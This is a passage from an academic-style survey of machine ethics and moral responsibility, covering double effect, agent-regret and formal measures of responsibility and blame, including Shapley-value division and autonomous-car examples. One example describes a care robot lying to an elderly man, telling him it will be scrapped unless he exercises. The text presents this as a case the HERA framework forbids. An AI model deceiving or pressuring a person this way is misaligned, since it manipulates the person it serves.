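| Means | no harm causes a benefit or prevents another harm | no benefit depends on a harm under the but-for test | the benefit would still occur without the people or things involved in the harm |
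| Proportion | the harm affects no more people than the benefit | total utility is above 0 | total utility is above a chosen positive threshold |

Berreby and colleagues' program permits diverting the train but forbids pushing the onlooker in front of it. Pushing the onlooker saves the workmen through the crash that kills the onlooker, so the harm is the means of rescue. Diverting the train would save the workmen even if the side track were empty.

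This result depends on treating the collision and the death as one event. Someone who pushes the onlooker could say that he needed only a heavy body on the track and would have been glad if the man had survived. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. If a programmer separated the collision, which stops the train, from the death that follows it, the collision alone would not remove the onlooker's right to life, so the program would no longer forbid the push. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test for intention had the same problem with the loop case.

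Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test depends less on how one divides up the events. If one removes the onlooker from the description, nothing stops the train, so the harm to him is a means. They admit that the test is hard to interpret when the same object appears in both effects. Warren Quinn avoids the problem differently, by asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something that serves the agent's purpose. The onlooker's death then counts against the push even if nobody intended it. Quinn thinks that an action that involves a victim in this way needs a greater benefit to justify it, but is not always wrong.

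HERA's but-for test creates a different problem in the boat case, in which four people will drown unless the crew throws the heaviest overboard. HERA permits throwing him because he would have died anyway, so the throw is not a but-for cause of his death, and the death is left out of the total. By the same reasoning, even a trivial benefit could justify throwing him. Under the CNESS test, the crew would have caused his death and would at least have to weigh it against the benefit.

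The means condition matters more in another of Lindner and colleagues' examples. A care robot persuades the elderly Mr Smith to exercise by falsely telling him that it will go to the junkyard if he does not. They give his false belief a utility of −1 and his health +5, so the total is positive. HERA still forbids the lie, because the robot uses the false belief to make him healthy.

The versions also differ on ties. If a trolley is heading for Bob and the agent can divert it towards Alice, Berreby and colleagues' rule permits the diversion because it harms no more people than it benefits. HERA forbids it because the utilities of one death and one rescue add up to 0, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's positive threshold also rules it out. The traditional wording, which requires a "proportionately grave reason", does not clearly settle the case.

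Modelling inaction causes further problems. Berreby and colleagues' agent must either divert the train or push the onlooker. If there were five people on the side track and one on the main track, both actions would be impermissible. This would look like a prohibition dilemma only because the programmers left out the option of doing nothing. HERA includes that option, but Lindner and colleagues treat it inconsistently, saying both that the doctrine cannot evaluate inaction and that it permits leaving the switch alone.

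The intention condition is vulnerable to bias. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. Many people might say that an agent who diverts a trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower intended the workman's death, but not if the agent does it to save five people. HERA relies on the modeller's list of intentions, so a modeller with this bias could build the moral verdict into the model before the software runs.

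### Three verdicts on the lesser harm

Even if an action satisfies the doctrine of double effect, the agent may still be responsible for the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that describing civilian casualties as side effects does not show that the people who caused them bear no responsibility. Similarly, an agent who diverts a trolley from five people and kills the man on the side track may still be responsible for his death.

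The agent could have prevented this particular man's death, and he caused it and foresaw it, so he meets the conditions of control, causation and knowledge for it. He is not responsible for the fact that somebody died, because he had no strategy to prevent that.

A second verdict is that he is responsible but not blameworthy. He may owe the man's family an explanation, and perhaps compensation, without having done anything wrong. This suits opponents of dilemmas, who would usually say that the lesser harm was permissible. Some defenders of dilemmas could also accept the verdict, on the grounds that he did wrong but is excused because he had no right option.

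The third verdict is that he is blameworthy to some degree. If leaving the lever alone has zero cost to him, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives him a degree of 1 for the man's death. The five people he saved don't affect that number, so it measures his influence on one death better than it measures how much blame he deserves overall. One could instead count only the deaths above the unavoidable minimum, as Naumov and Yew do when calculating the cost of an action. Diverting the trolley then scores 0 and doing nothing scores 4.

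Anyone who blames the agent for choosing the lesser harm must believe that he wronged the man and that having no better option does not fully excuse him. Sayre-McCord would call this blame unfair. If the agent did nothing to create the situation, the second verdict seems the most defensible, because it lets us acknowledge what he did to the man without demanding the impossible of him.

### Agent-regret

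An agent who is not blameworthy may still feel terrible about what he did. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. As Sussman explains in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (2014), Williams would expect the driver to feel something like self-reproach even if he was sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed. Williams called this feeling "agent-regret". A passer-by might be just as upset that the child died, but only the driver can regret having killed the child.

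Those who deny that genuine moral dilemmas exist can better explain what people feel after a terrible choice by appealing to agent-regret. The regret that McConnell proposed in place of guilt seems too weak for Sophie, because anyone who heard her story could feel it. Agent-regret is personal, like guilt, but does not require her to have done wrong.

The comparison with the driver is not exact. The driver caused the child's death without foreseeing it, and Sussman presents agent-regret as concerning acts for which someone is causally but not morally responsible. The agent at the lever knew that he would kill the man, so he has more to answer for than the driver, even if neither deserves blame.

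Other people also have to decide how to treat someone who has done harm without being at fault. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* argues that they should find ways to respond without blaming the person, and suggests that tort law and restorative justice could help. If a driver kills a child through no fault of his own, simply telling him that he has nothing to feel bad about might ignore the fact that he was the one who killed the child.

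Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's account of double effect requires a related attitude. An agent whose action has bad effects must prefer that the situation were different and that it did not have to act. They left this condition out of their formal version because it requires difficult reasoning about hypothetical circumstances. A machine could therefore satisfy all their formal conditions without preferring to stay out of dilemmas.

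### Dilemmas of the agent's own making

Such a preference matters because agents sometimes get themselves into dilemmas. Suppose a driver skips a brake inspection. Later his brakes fail, and he can only steer towards Alice or towards Bob. By then he cannot save both. But if he had had the brakes repaired, both would have lived, so he is also responsible for the fact that one of them died.

*Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* studies games in which agents decide one after another, and notes that whether an agent could have prevented an outcome depends on the order of the decisions. A method of assigning blame that considers only what happens after the brakes fail will therefore miss the driver's most important decision, which came earlier. Similarly, the man who made two incompatible promises could have declined to make the second.

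The driver's later choice still matters despite his earlier fault. If five people had been in Bob's place, the driver should still have steered towards Alice, and steering towards the five would have been a second fault. Equally, choosing the lesser harm would not excuse him for skipping the inspection. Hill made a similar point about the man with two promises.

The strategy test alone traces responsibility back too far. The driver could also have prevented the deaths by staying at home or never learning to drive. The knowledge condition excludes most of these earlier choices, because he had no particular reason to expect that driving to work would kill anyone, but he had good reason to expect trouble from neglected brakes. Foreseeing a possible dilemma is not enough for blame, however. A doctor who takes on a second patient knows that both might need him at the same moment, and it would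 usually be unreasonable to blame him for accepting that risk.

The unmanned aircraft's software may have had no earlier choice. If a mechanic missed the fault that forced the aircraft down, the mechanic could have prevented the crash but had no say in where it happened. The software could only have chosen the better site.

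## How responsibility is divided among several agents

In the unmanned aircraft case, the mechanic who missed the fault and the software that selected the village may both have caused the villagers' deaths. The investigators might then ask which of them is more responsible. The tests for actual causes only determine whether an event is a cause, so researchers have proposed numerical measures of responsibility. Some depend on how close an agent's action came to being decisive, and others on how much the agent could have added to a group's power to prevent the outcome.

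### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* starts with an election between Mr B and Mr G with eleven voters. If Mr B wins 11–0, each voter is a cause of his victory but seems less responsible for it than if he had won 6–5.

Under their definition, an action that did not cause the outcome has responsibility of degree 0. An action that did cause it has degree 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that action. If Mr B wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch to Mr G before a given voter's switch would make Mr B lose, so k = 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. If he wins 6–5, each of his six voters is decisive, so k = 0 and each has degree 1. The five who voted for Mr G have degree 0.

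The same calculation works for two assassins whose bullets strike together.

| Case | k | Degree of each cause | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr B wins 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 11/6 |
| Mr B wins 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Two bullets, either enough to kill | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Two bullets, both necessary to kill | 0 | 1 | 2 |

As the last column shows, these degrees need not add up to one, because the formula considers each agent separately. A court that wanted to divide damages would therefore need a further rule. American tort law sometimes does not divide damages at all. Under joint and several liability, if two people break a $100 bottle and one has no money, the owner can recover the full $100 from the other.

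An agent's degree of responsibility also depends on which imagined changes one allows. Suppose assassin 1's bullet strikes first. Her degree is 1 if one may hold fixed that assassin 2 missed. If one rules that out as unrealistic, one must instead imagine that assassin 2 did not shoot. That is one change, so assassin 1's degree falls to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern make the same point with an example of two children who throw rocks at a bottle.

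They admit that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of responsibility". A candidate's only supporter in a 1–0 vote has a degree of 1, and so does each of the hundred people who elect someone by 100–99, although each of the hundred may feel less responsible.

In another of their examples, two people dump garbage on a porch that can bear 999 pounds. One dumps 900 pounds, the other dumps 100, and the porch collapses. Chockler and Halpern say that each person has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but their definition gives each a degree of 1, because the porch would have held if either had stayed away. To reflect the unequal loads, Chockler and Halpern propose giving each variable a weight. An agent's degree is then the weight of their own action divided by the sum of that weight and the weight of the other necessary changes. Both people still get 1, because no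 other change is necessary. If the porch could bear only 99 pounds, either load would be enough to collapse it, and the weighted degrees would be 0.9 and 0.1.

The formula also has the faults of the 2001 Halpern-Pearl definition of causation, on which Chockler and Halpern based it. For example, if A loads B's gun but only C shoots the prisoner, A's degree of responsibility is 1/3, because two changes (B shoots and C does not) would make the death depend on the loading.

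### Degrees of blame

Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame that takes an agent's beliefs into account. It is the average degree of responsibility across the situations the agent considered possible before acting, weighted by the probability of each situation.

Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle contains a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman who had the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Each thought there was a one in ten chance that he had the live bullet, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

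The degree of blame is also 1/10 if all ten rifles contain live bullets and everybody knows it, because nine other marksmen would have to hold their fire before any one shot became decisive. The two situations seem quite different, since each marksman in the first probably does no harm but may be the only killer, while each in the second is certain to fire a shot that is enough to kill. Still, 1/10 may be more plausible than the 0 that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives a marksman who is certain that the others will shoot.

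An agent's degree of blame can depend on whether it is calculated from the agent's beliefs before or after the outcome. Suppose Joe sprays his cornfield with insecticide, which raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs Glenn $300, so before anyone knows whether he will catch one, the spraying costs him $30 on average. Then he catches a cold. The spraying added 10 of the 30 percentage points, so the probability that Joe caused the cold is 1/3. Joe's degree of blame is therefore 1/3, which Chockler and Halpern take to suggest damages of $100. They note that legal theorists have used beliefs from before the action, beliefs from after it, and the beliefs that the agent should have had.

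Their "blame" is weaker than blameworthiness because it does not depend on the agent's intentions or on whether the agent had a better option. On their definition, President Truman was partly to blame for the deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. To decide whether he acted wrongly, one would also have to ask what else he could have done and what would have happened as a result.

### Whether causation comes in degrees

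Chockler and Halpern treat responsibility as a matter of degree but causation as all or nothing. Some philosophers think causal contributions also come in degrees. Sartorio explains in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* why this question matters in the ethics of war. Jeff McMahan and Cécile Fabre argue that civilians, unlike soldiers, are not liable to attack because they typically contribute very little to an unjust war. This argument assumes that one person can make a smaller causal contribution than another.

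Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, Alex Kaiserman, and Sara Bernstein all allow for unequal contributions, but in different ways. Braham and van Hees define degrees of causation using the NESS test. Kaiserman thinks that events cause an outcome collectively, as a ring of people surrounds a tree. It makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded the tree more than Bob did, but she may have covered more of the ring. Likewise, on his view, one cause can contribute more than another without being "more of a cause".

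One argument that causation comes in degrees is that people compare causes all the time, and many of their comparisons seem true. *It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees* (2023) gives the example of Clement, who gets drunk after drinking a light beer and some moonshine. It seems sensible to say that the moonshine was more a cause of his drunkenness than the beer was.

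Sartorio thinks that this appearance is an illusion, and she tries to explain it away in *More of a Cause?* (2019). One of her objections is that there are conflicting ways to measure a contribution. An event could be more of a cause because it came closer to being necessary for the outcome, or closer to being sufficient for it. If either of two bullets is enough to kill a man, each shot is sufficient but not necessary. If only both bullets together can kill him, each shot is necessary but not sufficient. Whether a shot contributes more in the first case or the second depends on the measure, and it is hard to see what could settle which measure is right.

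Chockler and Halpern's formula in effect measures how close each agent's action came to being necessary for the outcome. If two assassins shoot the same victim, it gives each a responsibility of 1/2 when either bullet is enough to kill and 1 when both are needed. A measure of sufficiency would give each assassin a higher score in the first case than in the second.

Sartorio's objection seems strong against the idea that all causes can be ranked on a single scale. It is weaker against comparing the moonshine with the beer, because the moonshine probably came closer to being both necessary and sufficient. Someone who thinks causation comes in degrees could therefore say that only some contributions can be compared.

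Responsibility could come in degrees even if causation does not, because agents also differ in what they knew and controlled. Beckers treats causation as all or nothing but grades responsibility by the probabilities the agent assigns. The argument about civilians is harder to defend in this way, because a soldier and a civilian might know equally well that their country's war is unjust, and McMahan and Fabre would still want to distinguish them by what they contributed.

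### What a group could have prevented

A degree of blameworthiness based on one agent's action can miss what several agents could have done together. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe 100 fishermen who live by a lake. If at least ten of them overfish this year, all the fish will die. Each fisherman is almost certain that at least ten others will overfish, so they all overfish and the fish die. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, each fisherman's degree of blameworthiness is close to 0, because he could hardly have changed the probability that the fish would die. His beliefs were not unreasonable either, since his prediction came true. Yet the fishermen as a group seem clearly to blame.

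Friedenberg and Halpern therefore begin by measuring the blame of every subgroup. They compare the actual probability of the outcome with its probability if the subgroup had coordinated, perhaps by installing sensors to monitor catches or by persuading politicians to limit them. They then calculate the subgroup's degree of blame with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, δ × (N − extra cost) / N. δ is how much the coordination would have lowered the probability of the outcome, and the extra cost includes the cost of coordinating. The degree of blame is 0 if the subgroup had no feasible alternative.

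A group can do anything that some of its members could do without the rest, so adding members never lowers its degree. Under Naumov and Tao's strategy test, any coalition that contains a blameable coalition is also blameable, even if the extra members are bystanders. A group's degree therefore does not show how much to blame any particular member.

Friedenberg and Halpern divide a group's degree of blameworthiness among its members using the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for distributing the benefits of cooperation. Each agent's share is the amount they add to the group's degree when they join, averaged over all the orders in which the agents could join one at a time. A bystander adds nothing in any order, so their share is 0.

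Suppose a tank is leaking poison into a river. Only A has the key to the valve, and it takes two people to close it. Either B or C could have helped, but all three did nothing. If coordination would have cost nothing, A and B together have a degree of 1 because they could certainly have stopped the leak. So do A and C, and so do all three. A alone has a degree of 0, as do B and C without A. There are six orders of joining:

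| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2/3** | **1/6** | **1/6** |

A gets the most responsibility because nobody could have closed the valve without A, while B and C could have replaced each other. Chockler and Halpern's formula instead gives all three the same degree, 1/2, because each person's inaction could have been made decisive by changing what one other person did.

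Costs can move blame from one agent to another. Suppose C's phone was off, so that bringing C to the valve would have had an extra cost of 0.6 × N. A and C together now have a degree of only 0.4, while A and B together still have a degree of 1. The averages become about 0.57 for A, 0.37 for B and 0.07 for C. Because the group's total is unchanged, C's excuse more than doubles B's share, even though B's own situation has not changed. This makes sense if blame depends on how much the others needed B, but B may reasonably find it unfair.

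Friedenberg and Halpern defend the Shapley value by listing three requirements for any division of blame:

- Efficiency: the members' degrees add up to the degree of the whole group.
- Symmetry: renaming the agents makes no difference.
- Strong monotonicity: if an agent adds at least as much to every group in one scenario as in another, the agent's degree is at least as high.

The economist H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three conditions. Anyone who prefers another division must therefore reject at least one of them.

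Efficiency is the most questionable. The philosopher D. E. Cooper argued in 1968 that collective responsibility is not always divisible. He compared it to the flavour of a delicious stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine and not from a definite amount that each contributes. If he is right, a group can be to blame even when there is no correct way to divide all of its blame among the members.

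### The committee

In Friedenberg and Halpern's example, a committee of seven votes on a bill that needs four votes to pass. Everyone agrees it would be better for the bill to pass, but members may benefit from opposing it, perhaps because their constituents dislike it. Five members vote no, and the bill fails.

Member 1, who voted no, believed that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that any n members could use social pressure to raise everyone's chance by 5n percentage points, at a cost of 100n. If she took part, she could also change her own vote at a further cost of 2,000.

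If all seven applied pressure, each of the other six would have a 95% chance of voting yes. The bill's chance of passing would rise by about 0.453, at a cost of 700. The published figures fit N = 5,000, which makes the group's degree

0.453 × (5,000 − 700) / 5,000 ≈ 0.390

The table shows how the results change when one thing about the member is different. Each row uses that member's own beliefs and costs.

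| Member | Difference from member 1 | Group's degree | Member's degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | changing her own vote costs 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | pressure adds only 3n points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 4 | pressure costs 150n | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| 5 | the others have a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| 6 | she voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Member 2 is more blameworthy than member 1 because she could have changed her vote more easily. Member 3 is also slightly more blameworthy than member 1, even though she thought that pressure was less effective and the group could therefore have achieved less. Her own vote matters more if persuading other people does not work well.

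Member 6 voted for the bill but still receives some blame, because she could have put pressure on the others. Her degree of blame is small, though blaming her at all may seem harsh.

The requirement of efficiency applies only within a row. If one judges each member by her own beliefs, the seven degrees need not add up to the blame of any group. Friedenberg and Halpern say it is unclear what a group's beliefs would be. They suggest using either one agent's beliefs or those that society considers reasonable. A court would have to choose one of these before dividing the blame.

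### Agents who could not have coordinated

It would be unfair to blame the fishermen for failing to coordinate if they had no means of doing so, and Friedenberg and Halpern agree. In their account, if no two fishermen shared a language, the cost of coordinating would be so high that the group's degree of blame, and therefore every member's, would be close to 0.

They treat unwillingness differently. If the fishermen could have lobbied for a limit on catches but did not want to pay for it, the possibility still counts against them. This seems right for the whole group, because otherwise a group could excuse itself by not caring.

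However, this way of dividing blame may be unfair to particular members. Suppose one fisherman spent months asking the others to accept a limit, but they refused, and he ended up overfishing like everyone else. If the model contains only the men's decisions about fishing and the costs of coordinating, it may not distinguish him from the men who refused. By symmetry, he would then get the same share of the blame as they do.

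A more detailed model could include his attempt. But Friedenberg and Halpern assign costs to coordination directly because they think it could be impossible to describe all the ways people might come to cooperate. The verdict then depends heavily on who estimates those costs.

### Limited knowledge and uncertain results

A group that can coordinate may still not know enough to prevent the harm. Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2019) used the Shapley value to divide responsibility in games whose players act at the same time with limited knowledge. In such games, a group usually counts as able to prevent an outcome only if it has one plan that works in every situation its members cannot tell apart from the real one. Suppose the leaking tank had two valves, and turning the wrong one would have made the leak worse. If nobody knew which was which, A and B could have stopped the leak by luck, but they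 had no plan that was certain to work.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues assumed that actions have predictable results. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, drop this assumption. In their main example, two autonomous cars approach a junction in snow and will collide unless at least one stops. Braking fails to stop the first car with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. Neither car brakes, and they crash.

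Mu and Najib divide responsibility by asking how likely the crash would be if some of the cars acted as they actually did and the rest did their best to prevent it.

| Cars that still do not brake | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| both | 1 |
| only the first | 0.6 |
| only the second | 0.2 |
| neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

The Shapley value then averages what each car's failure to brake adds to this probability. There are two orders of joining, so the degrees are

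first car: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

second car: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The first car is more responsible because its brakes were more likely to work. The degrees add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the risk neither car could have removed.

Friedenberg and Halpern would instead measure how much each group could have lowered the probability of the crash. The first car could have lowered it by 0.8, the second by 0.4, and both together by 0.88. The Shapley values are again 0.64 for the first car and 0.24 for the second. The methods always agree if coordination is free and each group can change only its own members' actions.

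Mu and Najib also give a yes-or-no definition of responsibility, based on the NESS test. An agent is responsible if it belongs to a group whose strategies guaranteed the outcome, and the other members' strategies alone did not guarantee it. This definition fits poorly with their degrees of responsibility. Suppose the second car brakes, the first does not, and they crash because the second car slides. No group's strategies guaranteed the crash, so neither car is responsible under the yes-or-no definition. But the first car raised the probability of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6, so its degree of responsibility is 0.48, which seems closer to the truth.

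### Agents that anticipate the attribution

Mu and Najib add an operator for these degrees to a logic for reasoning about what groups of agents can achieve. The logic already had operators for probabilities and rewards. The new operator can express statements such as "under these strategies, the first car's degree of responsibility for a crash is at most 0.5". This statement is false when neither car brakes. A program can check any statement in the logic using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, the same upper limit as for the logic without degrees. The check may still take a long time.

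An autonomous agent could use the same calculation before it acts. In Mu and Najib's framework, an agent that anticipates the attribution chooses a strategy to maximise

expected payoff − λ × degree of responsibility

where λ is how much the agent cares about being responsible. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no agent would gain by changing its own.

In the worked example, the first car brakes with probability 0.42 and the second with probability 0.625. These values are unreliable because the formulas used to derive them contradict the earlier calculation. For two cars that never brake, the formulas give a crash probability of 0 instead of 1.

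In a simpler example with consistent numbers, suppose not braking saves each car time worth 1, λ is 3, and each car's software counts the crash only through that car's degree of responsibility. If the first car does not brake, its degree is at least 0.48, giving a penalty of at least 1.44, so it will brake. The second car's degree for not braking is then only 0.08, giving a penalty of 0.24, so it will not brake. The probability of a crash is therefore 0.2, compared with 0.12 if both braked. The second car would brake only if λ were above 12.5.

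The penalty gives the second car little reason to be careful because its poor brakes limit its degree of responsibility. A manufacturer could also halve the first car's responsibility by fitting worse brakes. If that car's chance of failing to stop were 0.6, like the second car's, its degree of responsibility when neither car brakes would fall from 0.64 to 0.32. To avoid this, the model would have to include the earlier decision about the brakes, just as it must include a driver's decision to skip a brake inspection.

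### How people divide responsibility

Chockler (2016) writes in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the degree of responsibility matches how people allocate responsibility "at a qualitative level". In an experiment that Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado published in 2010, participants played a game with three computer players in which everyone counted triangles in complicated diagrams. The rule for combining the four players' answers into a group result differed between participants. After each round, participants said how responsible each player was. Their judgements varied with the rule, and Chockler and Halpern's formula predicted them better than the other models that Gerstenberg and Lagnado tried.

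Chockler and Halpern's formula gives two agents the same degree of responsibility when their actions play the same causal role. It therefore does not explain why Kirfel and Lagnado's participants judged such agents differently. They held the typical agent more responsible when either action was enough to produce the outcome, and they held the atypical agent more responsible when both actions were necessary.

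Formulas that include the agents' beliefs do better. Suppose the typical agent acts 90% of the time and the atypical agent 10%, each knows how often the other acts, and on this occasion both act. The table gives the results without the α term in Beckers's formula, which does not change the order.

| Formula | Either enough: typical | Either enough: atypical | Both necessary: typical | Both necessary: atypical |
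|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern, responsibility | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Chockler and Halpern, blame | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Beckers | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The typical agent expects the other agent not to act, so her own action seems to her to decide the outcome when either action is enough, but to make no difference when both are necessary. Beckers notes that Kirfel and Lagnado's own account explains the case where both actions are necessary but has trouble with the case where either is enough.

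Their finding doesn't favour either Beckers's formula or the degree of blame, because both put the agents in the right order. The formulas differ most for the atypical agent when either action is enough. He was nearly certain that the outcome would happen anyway, but his action was also enough to bring it about, so Chockler and Halpern give him a degree of blame of 0.55. Without the α term, Beckers gives him only 0.1. An experiment that measured how much responsibility people assign to such an agent, and not only whom they blame more, could help determine how large α should be.

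## Outcomes for which no individual seems responsible

The formulas for dividing responsibility apply only when there is responsibility to divide. But several people can together produce a terrible outcome even though none of them seems to meet the conditions for responsibility. This can happen when no single act made a noticeable difference, when nobody knew enough to foresee the outcome, or when the group reached a conclusion that none of its members believed.

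### Harmless torturers

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim. At first, each torturer turns the switch on his own victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

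Parfit thought the torturers still act wrongly. On his view, an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. A torturer might reply that no victim would have felt better if he had stayed at home.

Shelly Kagan argued in 2011 that no such case is possible. If a victim feels nothing at the start and severe pain at the end, there must be some press after which he would describe his pain differently. That press makes a noticeable difference, and each torturer risks being the one who makes that press. The same reasoning applies to a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. A customer has a one in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more chickens, so on average her purchase leads to one more death.

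Julia Nefsky replied that a change in the victim's answer does not prove that his pain changed at that press. "Severe pain" is a vague term, like "heap". Someone who must answer after every press will switch answers at some point, but exactly where may be arbitrary. If no press makes a noticeable difference, no torturer risks making one. Nefsky thinks that an act can contribute to an outcome without making a difference to it, so she does not conclude that individual acts are pointless. Walsh, writing about climate change and consumer choices, accepts that such contributions need not be superfluous. But he denies that the individuals act wrongly, and he holds the collective responsible for reducing the harm.

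The dispute also affects the NESS test, which requires a set of presses just sufficient for severe pain. If severe pain began at exactly 900 presses, every torturer's press would be a cause, like every vote in an 11–0 election. If it begins at no exact number, the test gives no clear answer. One could apply the test to the electric current, which has exact values, but the harm at issue is the pain.

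### Many hands

So many officials contribute to government decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the results. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the "problem of many hands" in 1980, and it also arises in companies.

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. The officer who should have checked them had gone to the bridge, and the captain assumed they were closed because nobody had told him otherwise. The bridge had no light to show whether the doors were open or closed.

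Each man lacked a fact that would have made him stop the ship, but each could have found it out. Several people may therefore have been responsible, even if it was difficult to establish who they were and how responsible each was.

Ignorance removes responsibility only if it was reasonable. Suppose the unmanned aircraft crashed because a sensor froze. An engineer knew that the sensor failed below −20°C, and a planner knew that the route crossed colder air. Neither had any reason to talk to the other, so neither could have foreseen the crash, although someone who knew both facts could have. One would then have to ask who organised the work so that the two never shared what they knew. If that person also acted reasonably, nobody would meet the knowledge condition.

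### The committee

Philip Pettit described a committee of three workers who must decide whether everyone in their firm should take a pay cut to fund a safety device. Under its rules, the pay cut goes ahead only if a majority answers yes to each of three questions: whether the danger is serious, whether the device would work, and whether the workers could bear the loss. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, set out the members' views like this:

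| Question | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the danger serious? | yes | yes | no | **yes** |
| Would the device work? | yes | no | yes | **yes** |
| Could the workers bear the loss? | no | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Is the pay cut justified? | no | no | no | **no** |

A majority answers yes to each of the first three questions, so the pay cut goes ahead, although every member thinks it unjustified. Pettit argues that if the spouses of the poorest workers complain, they can blame only the group, because each member can truthfully say that he opposed the pay cut and may have been unable to foresee the procedure's result. If Pettit is right, the pay cut is a responsibility void, an outcome that several agents produce but for which none of them individually meets the conditions of responsibility. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, counts the case among the prominent examples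 in this debate.

*The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) distinguishes responsibility voids from the problem of many hands. In a void, no individual is responsible for the outcome, whereas in a case of many hands someone may be responsible but impossible to identify.

### Whether the members escape responsibility

Braham and van Hees deny that the case establishes a void. Their argument has four premises:

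1. A person is responsible for an outcome if she acted autonomously, her conduct caused the outcome, and she had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to cause it.
2. Each member's votes were a cause of the pay cut.
3. Each member had an alternative that could not have caused it, namely voting no on all three questions.
4. That alternative was reasonable.

It follows that all three members are responsible.

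The second premise is true here even under the but-for test. If A had voted no throughout, for example, a majority would have denied that the danger was serious. But the general claim that voids are rare depends on the NESS test. If all three members had answered yes to everything, no member could have changed the result alone, so nobody would have caused it under the but-for test. Under the NESS test, at least one member is a cause whatever the votes.

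The argument also depends on the knowledge condition in the first premise, which concerns the probability of causing the outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition concerns the probability of the outcome itself, and under it each of the fishermen who emptied their lake was almost completely excused. Braham and van Hees discuss herders who ruin a shared pasture in the same way. They hold a herder responsible if his grazing helped cause the damage and he could reasonably have avoided this by keeping fewer cows. Keeping fewer cows would not be reasonable if his family would then starve.

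Under Naumov and Tao's stricter strategy test, a committee member is blameable only if she could have stopped the pay cut whatever the others did. No member could have, because the other two might have voted yes on everything, so again no individual is blameable.

Braham and van Hees's knowledge condition can also create responsibility voids. In Beckers's bomb case, it excuses assassin 2, who turned on his switch. It also excuses assassin 1, because leaving his switch off was no more likely to make him a cause than turning it on, so nobody is responsible for the explosion.

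Pettit's supporters will probably reject the fourth premise. To be sure of not causing the pay cut, A would have to vote that the danger was not serious and that the device did not work, although he believed the opposite. Braham and van Hees accept that the void exists if insincere votes are unacceptable. They think such votes are often fine when people disagree about values or interests, but are less sure about factual questions, especially if the voters are experts. The committee's questions are largely factual, so the premise looks weak in the case it is supposed to resolve.

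Frank Hindriks gives a better reply. He argues that it is always acceptable to vote for the truth, whatever one believes. Suppose the committee's rule is sound but the pay cut was unjustified. Then at least one of the three answers was false, and two members gave it. If the device does not work, A and C were wrong to say that it does, and they are responsible unless their mistake was reasonable. If all three answers were true, the committee's own standard justified the pay cut, and the members were wrong to oppose it. So even when members vote sincerely, a troubling void requires a reasonable mistake, as in the frozen sensor case.

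In *Voids or Fragmentation*, a later work, Braham and van Hees concede that their case against voids is not very convincing outside committees. For example, two friends might agree to meet but forget to say where, and each go to a different one of two equally likely places. Neither is responsible for the failure to meet, because going to the other place would have been just as likely to lead to it. Coordination failures can also be serious. Braham and van Hees cite the economist Samuel Bowles, who argues that one such failure among sharecroppers in India helps to keep them poor.

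### Cooperation and competition

*Responsibility Voids and Cooperation* (Duijf 2018) defines a void more narrowly, as an outcome for which the group is morally responsible but no member is. Under this definition, it matters how the members ought to have reasoned. Each may properly ask "What should I do?" in a competitive situation, but in a cooperative one each should ask "What should we do?" and then do her part.

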